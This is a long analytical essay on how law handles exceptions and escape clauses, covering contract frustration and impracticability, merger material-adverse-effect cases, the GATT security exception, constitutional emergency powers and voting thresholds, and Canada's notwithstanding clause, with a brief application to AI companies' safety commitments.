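English courts will sometimes release the parties from a contract that has no force majeure clause, under a doctrine called frustration. In 1863 a court excused the owners of a London music hall who had let it for concerts, because the hall burned down before the concerts took place. In 1903 another court excused a man who had hired rooms to watch Edward VII's coronation procession, after the king fell ill and the procession did not take place. He could still have used the rooms and paid for them, but he no longer had the reason for which he hired them. Frustration ends a contract and cannot suspend it temporarily, and courts are reluctant to find it.

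American law has a somewhat looser test for sales of goods. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, excuses a seller if an event makes performance "impracticable" and the contract rested on the basic assumption that the event would not happen. The New York State Senate's version, *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, also protects a seller who obeys a government order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid.

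"Impracticable" is a lower standard than "impossible", but it still excludes most commercial disappointments. Under the official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the code, higher costs alone do not excuse performance unless an unforeseen event has changed its essential nature. A rise or collapse in the market is not an excuse either, because fixed-price contracts are meant to cover that risk. A severe shortage caused by war, an embargo or a local crop failure can excuse performance.

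In *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City Sch. Dist* (1974), the New York Supreme Court applied these rules to a milk supplier whose raw milk costs had risen by 23 percent, and ruled against the supplier. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City School District*, the court reasoned that an experienced business could have foreseen the rise and asked for a clause adjusting the price. The court accepted that an extreme cost can amount to impracticability, and quoted an older case in which gravel had become so expensive to dig out that it might as well not have been there.

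Judges have to decide these cases without instruction from the parties, and economists have proposed a principle for doing so. Posner and Rosenfield (1977), in *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law*, argued that the loss should fall on whichever party could have prevented the event more cheaply or, if neither could have prevented it, on the one that could have insured against it more cheaply. *In Defense of the Impossibility Defense* quotes a passage in which they say there is no functional distinction between impossibility, frustration and impracticability cases.

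Suppose the flood has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 million loss, which is an expected loss of $20,000. If the pipe company could prevent the loss with a $5,000 wall, making the company liable gives it a reason to build the wall. If no wall would help, and the customer could insure against the loss for $22,000 while the company would pay $30,000, excusing the company saves $8,000, which the two sides can share by adjusting the price. They would presumably have agreed to this if they had thought about it.

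Firms do not seem to write their contracts this way. *The Impossibility of Simple Models of Impossibility in Contract Law* (Bayern 2019) reviews a study by Uri Benoliel of contracts from sophisticated firms. Most left the traditional legal rule in place. Of the minority that changed it, none explicitly put the risk on the party better able to bear it, and few had terms that even seemed consistent with doing so. This is a serious objection to a theory about what the parties would have wanted, though not a conclusive one, since firms may keep the traditional rule to avoid the expense of negotiating over remote events. A judge who applies the theory also has to estimate, after the event, what insurance would have cost each side, which cannot be easy.

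### A trigger that a court found met

Merger agreements contain some of the most closely argued triggers in business. Months can pass between signing and completing a takeover, and a "material adverse effect" clause lets the buyer walk away if the target deteriorates badly in the meantime. Courts have rarely ruled that a buyer could do so, but Laster did in the Akorn case.

In April 2017 Fresenius Kabi, a German pharmaceutical company, agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $34 a share, or about $4.3 billion. The agreement defined a material adverse effect, circularly, as anything with a material adverse effect on Akorn's business, results or financial condition. It excluded a long list of causes, including changes in the industry or the economy, new laws, wars and pandemics. Some of these exclusions, such as those for industry trends and pandemics, did not apply to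 the extent that the event hurt Akorn disproportionately compared with its peers. Fresenius therefore bore most of the general risks, and Akorn bore the risks of its own business. Laster notes that scholars defend this division with an argument much like Posner and Rosenfield's, that a seller is better able to prevent trouble in its own company and knows more about how likely it is.

In each of the four quarters after signing, Akorn's revenue was 27 to 34 percent lower than a year earlier. Its operating income fell by 84 percent in the first of those quarters and had become a loss by the end of the year. Akorn had lost an important contract, and new competitors had entered the market for its three top products.

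A steep fall in earnings was not enough, because a buyer must show that the damage will last for years rather than months. In an earlier case, a Delaware court refused to release the buyer of a beef producer whose quarterly earnings fell by 64 percent after a harsh winter and then recovered. In Akorn's case, Laster found no reason to expect the company's new competitors to leave. Analysts had cut their forecasts of Akorn's earnings for 2018 to 2020 by more than 60 percent, compared with 11 to 15 percent for similar companies.

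Fresenius had a separate ground. Anonymous letters led it to investigate Akorn's laboratories, where it found pervasive problems with the data Akorn used to show regulators that its drugs were safe and effective. Akorn had promised that it complied with the rules. Laster estimated that fixing the problems would cost about $900 million, or 21 percent of Akorn's value, and held that this was also material.

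Akorn replied that Fresenius had known about these risks when it signed. Laster rejected the argument because the parties could have limited the clause to unforeseeable events but had not. He added that the events were unexpected in any case. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the result in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018), two days after the case was submitted for decision.

A buyer tried something similar during the pandemic and failed. In March 2020 the private equity firm Kohlberg agreed to buy DecoPac, a supplier of cake decorations. DecoPac's sales then plunged as lockdowns began. In April 2021, in the Snow Phipps case, the same Delaware court ordered Kohlberg to complete the purchase. Sales had already started to recover, so the court did not expect lasting damage. The agreement also made the buyer bear the risk of any effects from government orders.

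Early in the pandemic, the French government declared that it would treat COVID-19 as force majeure and waived late-delivery penalties in public contracts. But as DWF points out, the declaration had no legal effect on contracts between private parties, and French courts remained free to decide case by case whether the pandemic met the tests for force majeure.

### Exceptions whose user is the judge

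A self-judging clause lets the party that wants to use an exception decide whether its trigger has been met. Arms treaties that let a state withdraw to protect its "supreme interests" are close to this type. The most heavily litigated example is Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception in the world trade rules.

Article XXI lets a government withhold security information and carry out its duties under the United Nations Charter. Its central paragraph also allows "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to the arms trade or military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

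The dispute is about how much of the paragraph the words "which it considers" cover. If they cover all of it, a government can decide that an emergency exists, and nobody can review the decision. If they cover only the need for the action, an outside body can still review whether there was an emergency.

No WTO panel ruled until 2019 on whether it could review a member's use of the security exception in GATT Article XXI. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking road and rail freight from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Lorries and trains had to detour through Belarus, and some goods could not cross Russia without special permission. Russia argued that the panel could not review its measures because it had invoked Article XXI. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed that the panel could not judge the matter.

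In the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel rejected the view that a government can decide for itself whether its action falls within the exception's three categories. It reasoned that the categories exist to limit a government's discretion and could not do so if the government made that decision. The panel divided the exception into several questions and treated each differently.

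| Question | Who decides | How strict the review is |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel | Full review of the facts |
| Did the government act during it? | The panel | Full review of the facts |
| Which essential security interests were at stake? | The government | It must act in good faith and explain the interests well enough to show that they are genuine |
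| Could the action plausibly protect those interests? | The panel | The action must not be implausible |
| Was the action necessary? | The government | None |

On this reading, an emergency means armed conflict, the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic quarrels do not count. The further a situation is from war, the more fully a government must explain what it is protecting.

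Russia won under this test. It had barely described the emergency, at one point presenting it as a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country. But the United Nations General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict, and the panel found Russia's explanation minimally satisfactory. The panel also considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the conflict. Russia could therefore rely on an emergency that included its own annexation of Crimea, whereas a pipe company that had flooded its own factory could not have used the flood as an excuse.

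The panel found support in the records of the 1947 negotiations. A Dutch delegate worried about a "very big loophole", since a country could call the unsigned peace treaties an emergency and use that to protect its farmers. The American delegate replied that the exception had to leave room for real security measures without becoming a disguise for commercial ones. But the American also said that nobody could accuse a country using the exception of violating the agreement, although a country harmed by this could still seek some kind of redress. This suggests a different arrangement, in which other countries do not question a government's reasons but the government may have to make up for the harm, much as with trade safeguards. The record therefore supports the panel's power to hear such cases more clearly than its power to declare a violation.

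### The American steel tariffs

The panel's test was applied to harder cases in December 2022. In 2018, the United States had imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium under a law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a case. Johnson reports in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* that the United States argued that a worldwide oversupply of steel was an emergency in international relations. The Third World Network reports that the panels did not find that the tariffs came in a time of war or any such emergency, and recommended that the United States bring them into line with the trade rules.

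In USTR (2022), a statement from the US trade representative's office, the United States rejected the rulings and maintained that WTO panels had no authority to review questions of national security. *WTO finds US metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified* reports that the government also announced it did not intend to remove the tariffs. It took the same position later that month, when another panel ruled on its origin labels for goods from Hong Kong.

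In January 2023 the United States said it would appeal. The WTO's Appellate Body had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products* (Kobayashi 2024) explains that WTO members could not adopt the panel's report in China's case while an appeal was pending. The panel's ruling on the trigger therefore never became binding.

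Labelling the tariffs as a security measure also let the United States avoid the compensation rules that apply to safeguards, even though the tariffs failed to satisfy the security exception. China had retaliated with its own tariffs, arguing that the American tariffs were really safeguards, for which exporters have some right to retaliate. In 2023 a panel ruled against China. USTR (2023) welcomed the ruling for recognising the American tariffs as security measures. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* counts it as the first American win in the series. A government that can choose which exception to invoke will tend to choose one with a weak judge and no compensation requirement.

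### Precise and broad triggers

A precise trigger is hard to stretch, but it can miss an emergency that its drafters did not foresee. Wording it more broadly reduces that risk but lets in more doubtful claims.

When the buyer in a merger pays in shares, the agreement often lets a party leave if the value of those shares moves by 15 or 20 percent. Anyone can check this from published prices, so there is little to argue about. But such a trigger would not have let Fresenius out of its deal when it discovered unreliable laboratory data. The broad clause did cover the problem, but establishing that took a five-day trial with 1,892 exhibits.

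Because the wording was broad, Laster also had to choose the threshold himself. He found little authority on whether a loss of about a fifth of a company's value was material, and relied partly on his own intuition. As a rough check, he noted that investors call a 20 percent fall in share prices a bear market, and that buyers who claim a material adverse effect at the target obtain an average price cut of 15 percent. He warned against treating any percentage as a fixed test. His reasoning is careful, but neither company could have known in 2017 what threshold a court would apply.

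Drafters often combine the two approaches. The Akorn agreement had a broad trigger with precise exclusions, while Article XXI lists fairly precise categories and ends with a broad one. Disputes then tend to be about the broad part. Both Russia's case and the steel cases depended on what counts as an "emergency", not on a precise category such as nuclear materials.

A very narrow exception may also lead a party to use an override instead, as in Peru. Numerical triggers have another weakness when the party they bind also produces the numbers, as a government does with its economic statistics.

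The choice between a broad and a precise trigger depends heavily on who will judge whether it has been met. The pilot's emergency exception can be broad because others review its use. If whoever invokes a broad trigger is also the final judge, the exception comes close to an override. When no independent judge is available, a precise trigger is safer because outsiders can check whether the event has happened. It will exclude some real emergencies, and the drafters have to decide whether to accept that.

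### Competition and lost profit

These doctrines suggest that, by ordinary force majeure standards, a rival's progress or a loss of profit would rarely excuse an AI company from a safety commitment, though no court appears to have tested this. Both are foreseeable, because any company in a competitive industry knows when it makes a commitment that rivals will improve their products and that keeping the commitment may reduce its sales. Neither event prevents the company from keeping the commitment. A rival's new product makes it more expensive to delay a release or keep a safeguard, but higher costs alone did not excuse the milk supplier in New York.

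New competitors were the main reason the trigger was met in the Akorn case, but the case is not a counterexample, because their arrival released only Fresenius, which had agreed to buy the company. Laster treated competition for Akorn's products as a risk that Akorn had to bear.

The company has a better argument in frustration of purpose. If it promised to withhold a dangerous product to keep anyone from having access to it, and a rival then releases an equivalent, keeping the promise may seem as pointless as paying for a view of a cancelled procession. This argument could occasionally succeed, but it would fail if the promise still did some good, for example by limiting how many people could obtain the product. It would also be weak if the company had expected rivals to catch up, because the company could hardly claim it had assumed they wouldn't.

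The inference covers only the excuses the law would supply if the commitment included none. Parties can agree to broader excuses, and Laster enforced the merger clause as the companies had written it. A company that wants to be released when a rival moves ahead therefore needs to write that into the commitment, along with what it would have to prove about the rival.

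## Constitutional emergency powers and voting thresholds

A court can take months to decide whether a contract's escape clause was triggered, because it can usually compensate the injured party with money. A government that believes the country is in danger wants to act the same day, and people may have spent months in detention by the time a judge rules. Many constitutions therefore require the legislature to vote on whether a state of emergency may continue. How well this works depends on the size of the required majority and on whether the emergency continues or ends if no vote is held.

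A state of emergency is a declared period in which a government may lawfully do things that the constitution normally forbids. About nine in ten national constitutions provide for one. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2016, and 99 governments did so in spring 2020, during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Countries differ in who may declare an emergency. Under Article 16 of the French constitution, the president alone decides whether a threat is serious enough and how long the emergency lasts. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) notes that only Charles de Gaulle had used the article, in 1961. De Gaulle faced a real military revolt in Algeria, but he kept his special powers for months after it had collapsed. Germany requires a vote of parliament, with a two-thirds majority if an armed attack is imminent.

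Emergency powers may include suspending some rights, concentrating decisions in the central executive and even delaying elections, according to International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*. Some rights usually stay protected. The German constitution, for instance, lets the government hold people without a judicial hearing for at most four days. A government that restricts rights guaranteed by treaty may also have to declare a derogation.

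A state of emergency can end when the government lifts it, when the legislature votes to end it, or when it expires without a vote to renew it. Emergency powers differ from a plain override such as Canada's notwithstanding clause, which lets a legislature set aside certain rights without an emergency.

### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

The best-known example of an emergency power that went wrong is Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution. It let the president take whatever measures were necessary to restore public order, including using the army and suspending seven basic rights. The president had to inform the Reichstag, the lower house of parliament, which could cancel the measures by an ordinary majority, but another article let the president dissolve the Reichstag.

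In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the government's budget plan. President Hindenburg enacted it by emergency decree, and the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and issued the decree again. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. From then on, governments without a majority relied on the president's decrees. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while the president issued about sixty decrees.

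On February 28, 1933, the day after an arson attack on the Reichstag building, Hindenburg used Article 48 to suspend freedom of speech, freedom of assembly and protection from arbitrary arrest. Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks. The decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell.

The article's wording was only one cause. President Ebert had used the same powers in the early 1920s to defend the republic against armed revolts. By 1930 the president was less committed to the republic, and the Reichstag was too divided to support a government. Still, the Reichstag's power to cancel decrees was a weak check because the president could dissolve the Reichstag for using it.

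Requiring a two-thirds majority did not save the Weimar Republic. In March 1933 Hitler needed that majority to pass a law letting his cabinet legislate without parliament. He got it after the government had arrested or driven out the Communist members, and stormtroopers were in the building during the vote.

### Evidence from many countries

Weimar is a single case. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) compares constitutions more systematically by scoring six elements of their emergency rules and combining the scores into an index of how much extra power those rules grant.

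Governments do not always follow these rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115, or 13 percent, as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more likely under autocratic governments than democratic ones. Among 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, unlawful ones were also more common in countries that were in recession, had two legislative chambers, or had constitutions listing more grounds for an emergency.

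The result about grounds is surprising because a longer list should make it easier to declare an emergency lawfully. Long lists may encourage governments to see emergency powers as a normal tool. But drafters in unstable countries may also write longer lists because they expect more trouble, and 97 cases are too few to separate these explanations. The result about two chambers may have a simpler cause, since a government that needs approval from two bodies has more reason to skip the procedure, as Peru's did with its fiscal escape clause.

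The two economists also studied deaths in natural disasters, which a government can hardly invent. For a disaster of a given severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. The economists favor the explanation that some governments use a disaster as a pretext for gaining power. However, countries with poor public services may also tend to give their leaders sweeping powers, in which case the constitution would not have caused the extra deaths.

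In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if 5 in 100 democracies would have eroded in a given period anyway, the figure implies that about 8 in 100 would do so under an emergency.

Countries do not declare emergencies at random, so the comparison cannot show how much of the decline the emergencies cause. A country facing an insurgency is more likely both to declare an emergency and to lose democratic freedoms, and a leader who plans to take more power may declare an emergency as one step among several. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this in their title, which compares emergencies to a fever, a symptom of an illness that can also make it worse. They still applied the result to the United States in *Trump declared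 a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, warning that President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border raised real risks, although American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's had been.

Emergency powers may not be the main way crises damage democracy. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that, in the case of terrorism, the growth of a repressive state and of populist politics matters more. Leaders can also govern by decree without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes numerous presidential orders in India under Narendra Modi that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Stricter rules for declaring an emergency would not obviously have prevented this.

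### The National Emergencies Act

The United States shows how a legislature can lose control of emergencies even after passing a law to regain it. In the early 1970s, four presidential emergencies were still in force, the oldest of which Franklin Roosevelt had declared in response to the banking crisis of 1933. Harry Truman's 1950 declaration, made during the Korean War, had served as a legal basis for an embargo on Cuba.

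Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president could still declare an emergency alone, but had to publish the declaration, name the powers it would invoke and report to Congress. Each emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. Each house was to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it, and the two houses could end it by simple majorities, without the president's agreement.

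The yearly expiry proved a weak limit because the president can renew an emergency by publishing a notice and informing Congress. Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran was still in force in 2001, and later presidents kept renewing it. As of 2004, Ackerman reports, neither house had ever held one of the required six-monthly meetings, and courts had found no legal remedy for this failure.

Congress then lost its power to end an emergency by simple majorities. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes, which let Congress cancel an executive decision without sending a bill to the president. Congress amended the act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so if everyone votes, a president with the support of 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency going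 indefinitely. Even if Congress overrode the veto, the president could declare a new emergency the next day.

The clearest test came in 2019. Congress had given President Trump less money than he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, and in February he declared an emergency to use other funds. One poll cited by Weitzman (2021) found that 55 percent of Americans disapproved and 37 percent approved. The House of Representatives voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with 12 members of the president's party in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the required two thirds.

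Courts can still limit a president's use of emergency powers. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that gives the president broad economic powers against foreign threats. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the law does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). The decision upheld a ruling against two sets of tariffs, including one on imports from Canada, Mexico and China (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026).

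The Court decided the case on the question of which powers an emergency gives the president. It left the president free to decide that drug trafficking or a trade deficit is an emergency. By the time it ruled, importers had been paying some of the tariffs for about a year.

### Martial law in South Korea

Late on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and sympathising with North Korea. A military decree banned all political activity, including the assembly's, and soldiers went to the assembly building.

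South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members demand it. After President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, lawmakers hurried to the assembly building, and some climbed the fence to get past the police. At about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members were in the chamber, and all of them, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about three and a half hours later. The assembly impeached him that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

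If ending martial law had required two thirds of the full membership, the lawmakers would have needed 200 votes and failed that night. Under the American rule, Yoon could also have vetoed their decision. The low threshold for ending an emergency thus protected the legislature, as a high threshold for continuing one might.

But the vote also depended on luck and courage. Soldiers broke into the building but did not reach the chamber in time, and many seem to have been reluctant to use force against civilians. A voting rule is useless if the government can stop legislators from meeting, as Hitler's government partly did in 1933. Germany's present constitution reduces this danger by letting a joint committee of the two houses act if the full parliament cannot convene.

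### Ackerman's rising thresholds

A simple-majority threshold also has a weakness, since the government often controls a majority. Israel has been under an official state of emergency since its foundation, and when Ackerman described the rules in 2004, the legislature could renew it each year by majority vote. He proposed rules that would make an emergency steadily harder to extend.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Ackerman argued that terrorists could kill a great many people but could not replace the government of a stable democracy. He thought the larger danger was that politicians would respond to panic with permanent restrictions. He therefore wanted to give the government strong powers for a short time, above all the power to detain suspects on weaker evidence than the law normally requires.

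Under Bruce Ackerman's proposed scheme, the executive could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature was not in session. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority of the legislature approved it for two or three months. Renewing it for another two months would take 60 percent of the vote, the next renewal 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. After an emergency lapsed, the threshold for declaring a new one would fall at the same pace, so a government could not immediately start again at 50 percent.

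Ackerman sets the initial threshold low because legislators will approve almost anything just after an attack, so a higher one would gain little. As the months pass, those who first voted for the emergency can oppose it without looking weak. The rising threshold also gives opponents more influence, since fewer are needed to end the emergency; at 80 percent, 21 of 100 senators would be enough. A president who knows he will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use his powers carefully from the beginning.

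A leader using emergency powers would also have a reason to hide his mistakes. Ackerman therefore wants to give the opposition most seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and to give those committees full access to government documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the legislative majority would choose the one it found least offensive.

South Africa had already adopted a simpler version after emergency rule under apartheid. Under section 37 of its constitution, reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2*, a declaration of a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the members, and each later one needs 60 percent. The assembly must hold a public debate before each vote.

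Ackerman called this a breakthrough but doubted that 60 percent was enough. The African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats at the previous election, so it could have extended an emergency indefinitely without votes from other parties. In 2024 it won only 159 seats and would now need 81 votes from other parties. The strength of a fixed threshold therefore depends on how the seats are divided.

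### What a higher threshold filters out

Suppose that a committee of nine votes on requests for emergency powers. If a request is unjustified, each member has a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving it. If it is justified, each has an 80 percent chance of approving it. When members make their mistakes independently and each approves with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them approve is

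Σ C(9, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(9−*j*), summed over *j* from *k* to 9,

where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of nine. In a committee of this size, Ackerman's four thresholds happen to require five, six, seven and eight votes. The last two columns of the table show what happens if six members belong to one party and always vote together, while the other three still decide independently.

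| Votes needed | Ackerman's threshold | Unjustified requests that pass, all independent | Justified requests that pass, all independent | Unjustified requests that pass, six voting together | Justified requests that pass, six voting together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Majority | 9.9% | 98% | 30% | 80% |
| 6 | 60% | 2.5% | 91% | 30% | 80% |
| 7 | 70% | 0.4% | 74% | 20% | 79% |
| 8 | 80% | 0.04% | 44% | 6% | 72% |

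If voters decide independently, raising the threshold from five votes to seven stops nearly all the unjustified requests that would otherwise pass, but it blocks about a quarter of the justified ones. When the two kinds of request are equally common, the change is worthwhile only if wrongly granting emergency powers does at least 2.6 times as much harm as wrongly refusing them. That may well be true of the power to detain people without evidence, but it is less obviously true of the power to close a border during an epidemic.

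If members judged an emergency afresh at each vote, a rising threshold would be unnecessary. An unjustified emergency would survive four simple-majority votes only about once in ten thousand cases, while a justified one would survive 92 percent of the time. Ackerman's rising thresholds would reduce the survival rate of justified emergencies to 29 percent.

The case for rising thresholds is much stronger when members vote in blocs, as legislators usually do. If six of the nine members vote together, they can meet a requirement of five or six votes alone, as one party could in South Africa when it held two thirds of the seats. At eight votes, the bloc needs two of the three outsiders, and the share of unjustified requests that pass falls from 30 to 6 percent. Few justified requests fail if the outsiders judge each one on its merits. But if they oppose everything the government wants, a threshold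 of seven or more blocks every request, including justified ones.

If all nine members share one bias, so that they approve or refuse as a group, raising the threshold blocks no additional requests. An unjustified request passes 30 percent of the time whether the rule requires five votes or nine. Legislators can come close to voting as a group after an attack. In October 2001 the Senate passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, by 98 votes to 1. The House passed it by 357 to 66, and that 84 percent majority would have met even Ackerman's highest threshold.

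Ackerman replies that the panic will fade before the threshold reaches 80 percent. As evidence that enough legislators would then resist, he cites an American Civil Liberties Union scorecard. In the Congress that passed the PATRIOT Act, 115 of the 435 representatives sided with the organisation on at least 80 percent of 15 issues, and only 88 would be needed to block a renewal at the highest threshold. But those votes were on other questions, and a representative who generally defends civil liberties may still hesitate to end emergency powers that the president says are saving lives.

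### Objections and replies

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), the constitutional lawyers Tribe and Gudridge doubt that repeated votes would make legislators more careful. Drawing on research by Cass Sunstein, they note that people often suppress their doubts when others seem to agree, and that groups of like-minded people tend to move towards more extreme positions. Repeated discussion and supermajority rules may strengthen these tendencies. Undecided members might then join the majority, making the required 60 or 70 percent easier to reach than Ackerman expects. In the example of the nine voters, the voters' mistakes would become less independent with each vote.

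Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, replies that Sunstein's evidence comes from jurors, who are new to such decisions and deliberate in isolation, whereas politicians spend their careers listening to people with conflicting demands. He also quotes Alexander Hamilton, who thought improper views were far less likely to govern two thirds of both houses than a bare majority. Ackerman adds that if supermajority rules produced waves of agreement, critics ought to worry that the two-thirds rule makes it easier to override a president's veto.

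This reply seems largely persuasive about legislators in ordinary times. But politicians answer to voters, and frightened voters can push them all in the same direction even if the politicians never influence one another. Neither side has data on a legislature that voted under rising thresholds.

Tribe and Gudridge also fear that emergencies would become routine. Once a legal category of "emergency" exists, politicians may find it hard to deny that an attack qualifies. They imagine a legislator trying to explain to the families of a dozen people killed by terrorists at a shopping mall why the attack was not serious enough. If attacks came every five years and each led to a six-month emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule. Ackerman thinks that legislators would hesitate to vote for the powers again because they would first have to face complaints from innocent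 people released after 45 days in detention.

Scholars also disagree about what should trigger emergency powers. Ackerman would allow an emergency only after a major attack, because a government can too easily claim that one is coming. He had in mind Indira Gandhi, who declared an emergency in India in 1975 after a court found her guilty of electoral offences. Tribe and Gudridge object that powers to prevent attacks would have been more useful on September 10, 2001, than on September 12. In their view, much of the most effective work, such as translating and sharing intelligence, is undramatic and has to go on all the time, so narrow permanent powers would suit it better than broad temporary ones.

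They also doubt that anyone can confine an emergency's effects to its official dates. After September 11, courts cited the attacks in cases unrelated to terrorism. One upheld a law library's refusal to admit a man who had no photo identification showing his home address. Ackerman points out that all this happened without an emergency constitution, so it cannot show that having one would make things worse. That is fair, but for the same reason the episode is no evidence that his scheme would have contained the damage.

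Both sides agree that the National Emergencies Act failed. Under the act, an emergency continues if Congress neglects to review it, so the president has no reason to seek a vote. Ackerman's main remedy is to make emergencies lapse unless Congress renews them, which would require the president to ask for a vote every two months. This part of his argument does not depend on the exact percentages, and the border emergency supports it. Under a rule of automatic lapse, the 59 senators who opposed that emergency could have ended it by declining to renew it.

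Ackerman proposed his scheme as an ordinary law because the US Constitution is so hard to amend, and he acknowledges that a frightened majority could therefore repeal it or pass another law to get around it. He also warns that a president will not submit to repeated votes if other laws already grant similar powers without them, so he would repeal those laws when introducing the new system.

South Africa's constitution sets voting thresholds for emergency powers in section 37, but these did not apply to the government's pandemic response. In March 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law. That law does not allow the suspension of constitutional rights, but it was enough to support lockdowns and night-time curfews. A minister could extend the state of disaster a month at a time without a vote in the National Assembly, and it lasted just over two years.

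## Expiry dates and waiting periods

A sunset is an expiry date that ends a departure from a rule unless somebody decides to renew it. South Africa's state of disaster, for example, had a monthly one. A notice period delays the start of a departure. A country that wants to leave a treaty may have to announce its decision three months ahead, so that others can object and the pressure to leave has time to pass.

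### Canada's notwithstanding clause

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the bill of rights that Canada added to its constitution in 1982, combines a broad override with an expiry date. It lets the federal parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate "notwithstanding" certain Charter rights, including freedom of expression and religion, the rights of people under arrest, and equality before the law. It cannot be used to override the right to vote or minority-language rights. No emergency or other special circumstance is required, and an ordinary majority is enough, but the declaration must appear expressly in the law. The declaration lapses after five years at most, and the legislature can re-enact it any number of times, for up to five years each time.

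Brosseau and Dodsworth (2024), in *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter*, report that Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau agreed to let the override cover fundamental freedoms only if each use expired after five years. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg expected renewal to force periodic reconsideration, often by a different government. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *What is the Notwithstanding Clause* adds that five years roughly matches an electoral term, so voters can usually judge an override before it can be renewed.

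Quebec had refused to sign the constitutional deal. In protest, it attached the override to every law already in force and to every new law it passed until 1985. A new government then took office, mostly stopped the practice, and let the blanket override of 1982 expire after five years.

Quebec's override on shop signs also lapsed, under the same premier who had used it. In 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against a Quebec law that banned languages other than French on commercial signs. The province used the override to keep the ban for outdoor signs. When the override ran out in 1993, the government chose to allow other languages as long as French was "markedly predominant". The United Nations Human Rights Committee had recently found that the ban violated freedom of expression. Because the override expired, the government had to decide whether to defend the ban again, when it might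 have preferred to leave the matter alone.

Quebec's pension laws show that a renewal vote can involve little debate. Some of these laws gave benefits to teachers who had once belonged to religious orders, and others let women retire at 60 but men only at 65. In 1986 the province began shielding such rules from equality claims. *A Distinctive Quebec Theory and Practice of the Notwithstanding Clause* (Rousseau and Côté, 2017) lists renewals in 1991, 1996, 2001, 2004, 2009 and 2014, under governments of both main parties. One minister justified a renewal partly by saying it was "easier". In 2014 another told a committee that the five-yearly renewal had never been debated.

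The legislature may have been right to renew the pension overrides without debate. One minister explained that the earlier retirement age compensated women who had been paid less and had to resign if they married. But a man who objected to the rule could not rely on the legislature to examine it every five years, even though that was the purpose of the sunset.

Quebec also has a provincial charter, and overrides of it do not expire. Rousseau and Côté found that six laws still in force overrode only the provincial charter, including a 1976 law on juries that the legislature never had to renew. The only overrides of the Canadian Charter still in force were in five pension laws. This suggests that expiry dates remove overrides that nobody cares to defend, though some would probably have disappeared anyway as the laws around them changed.

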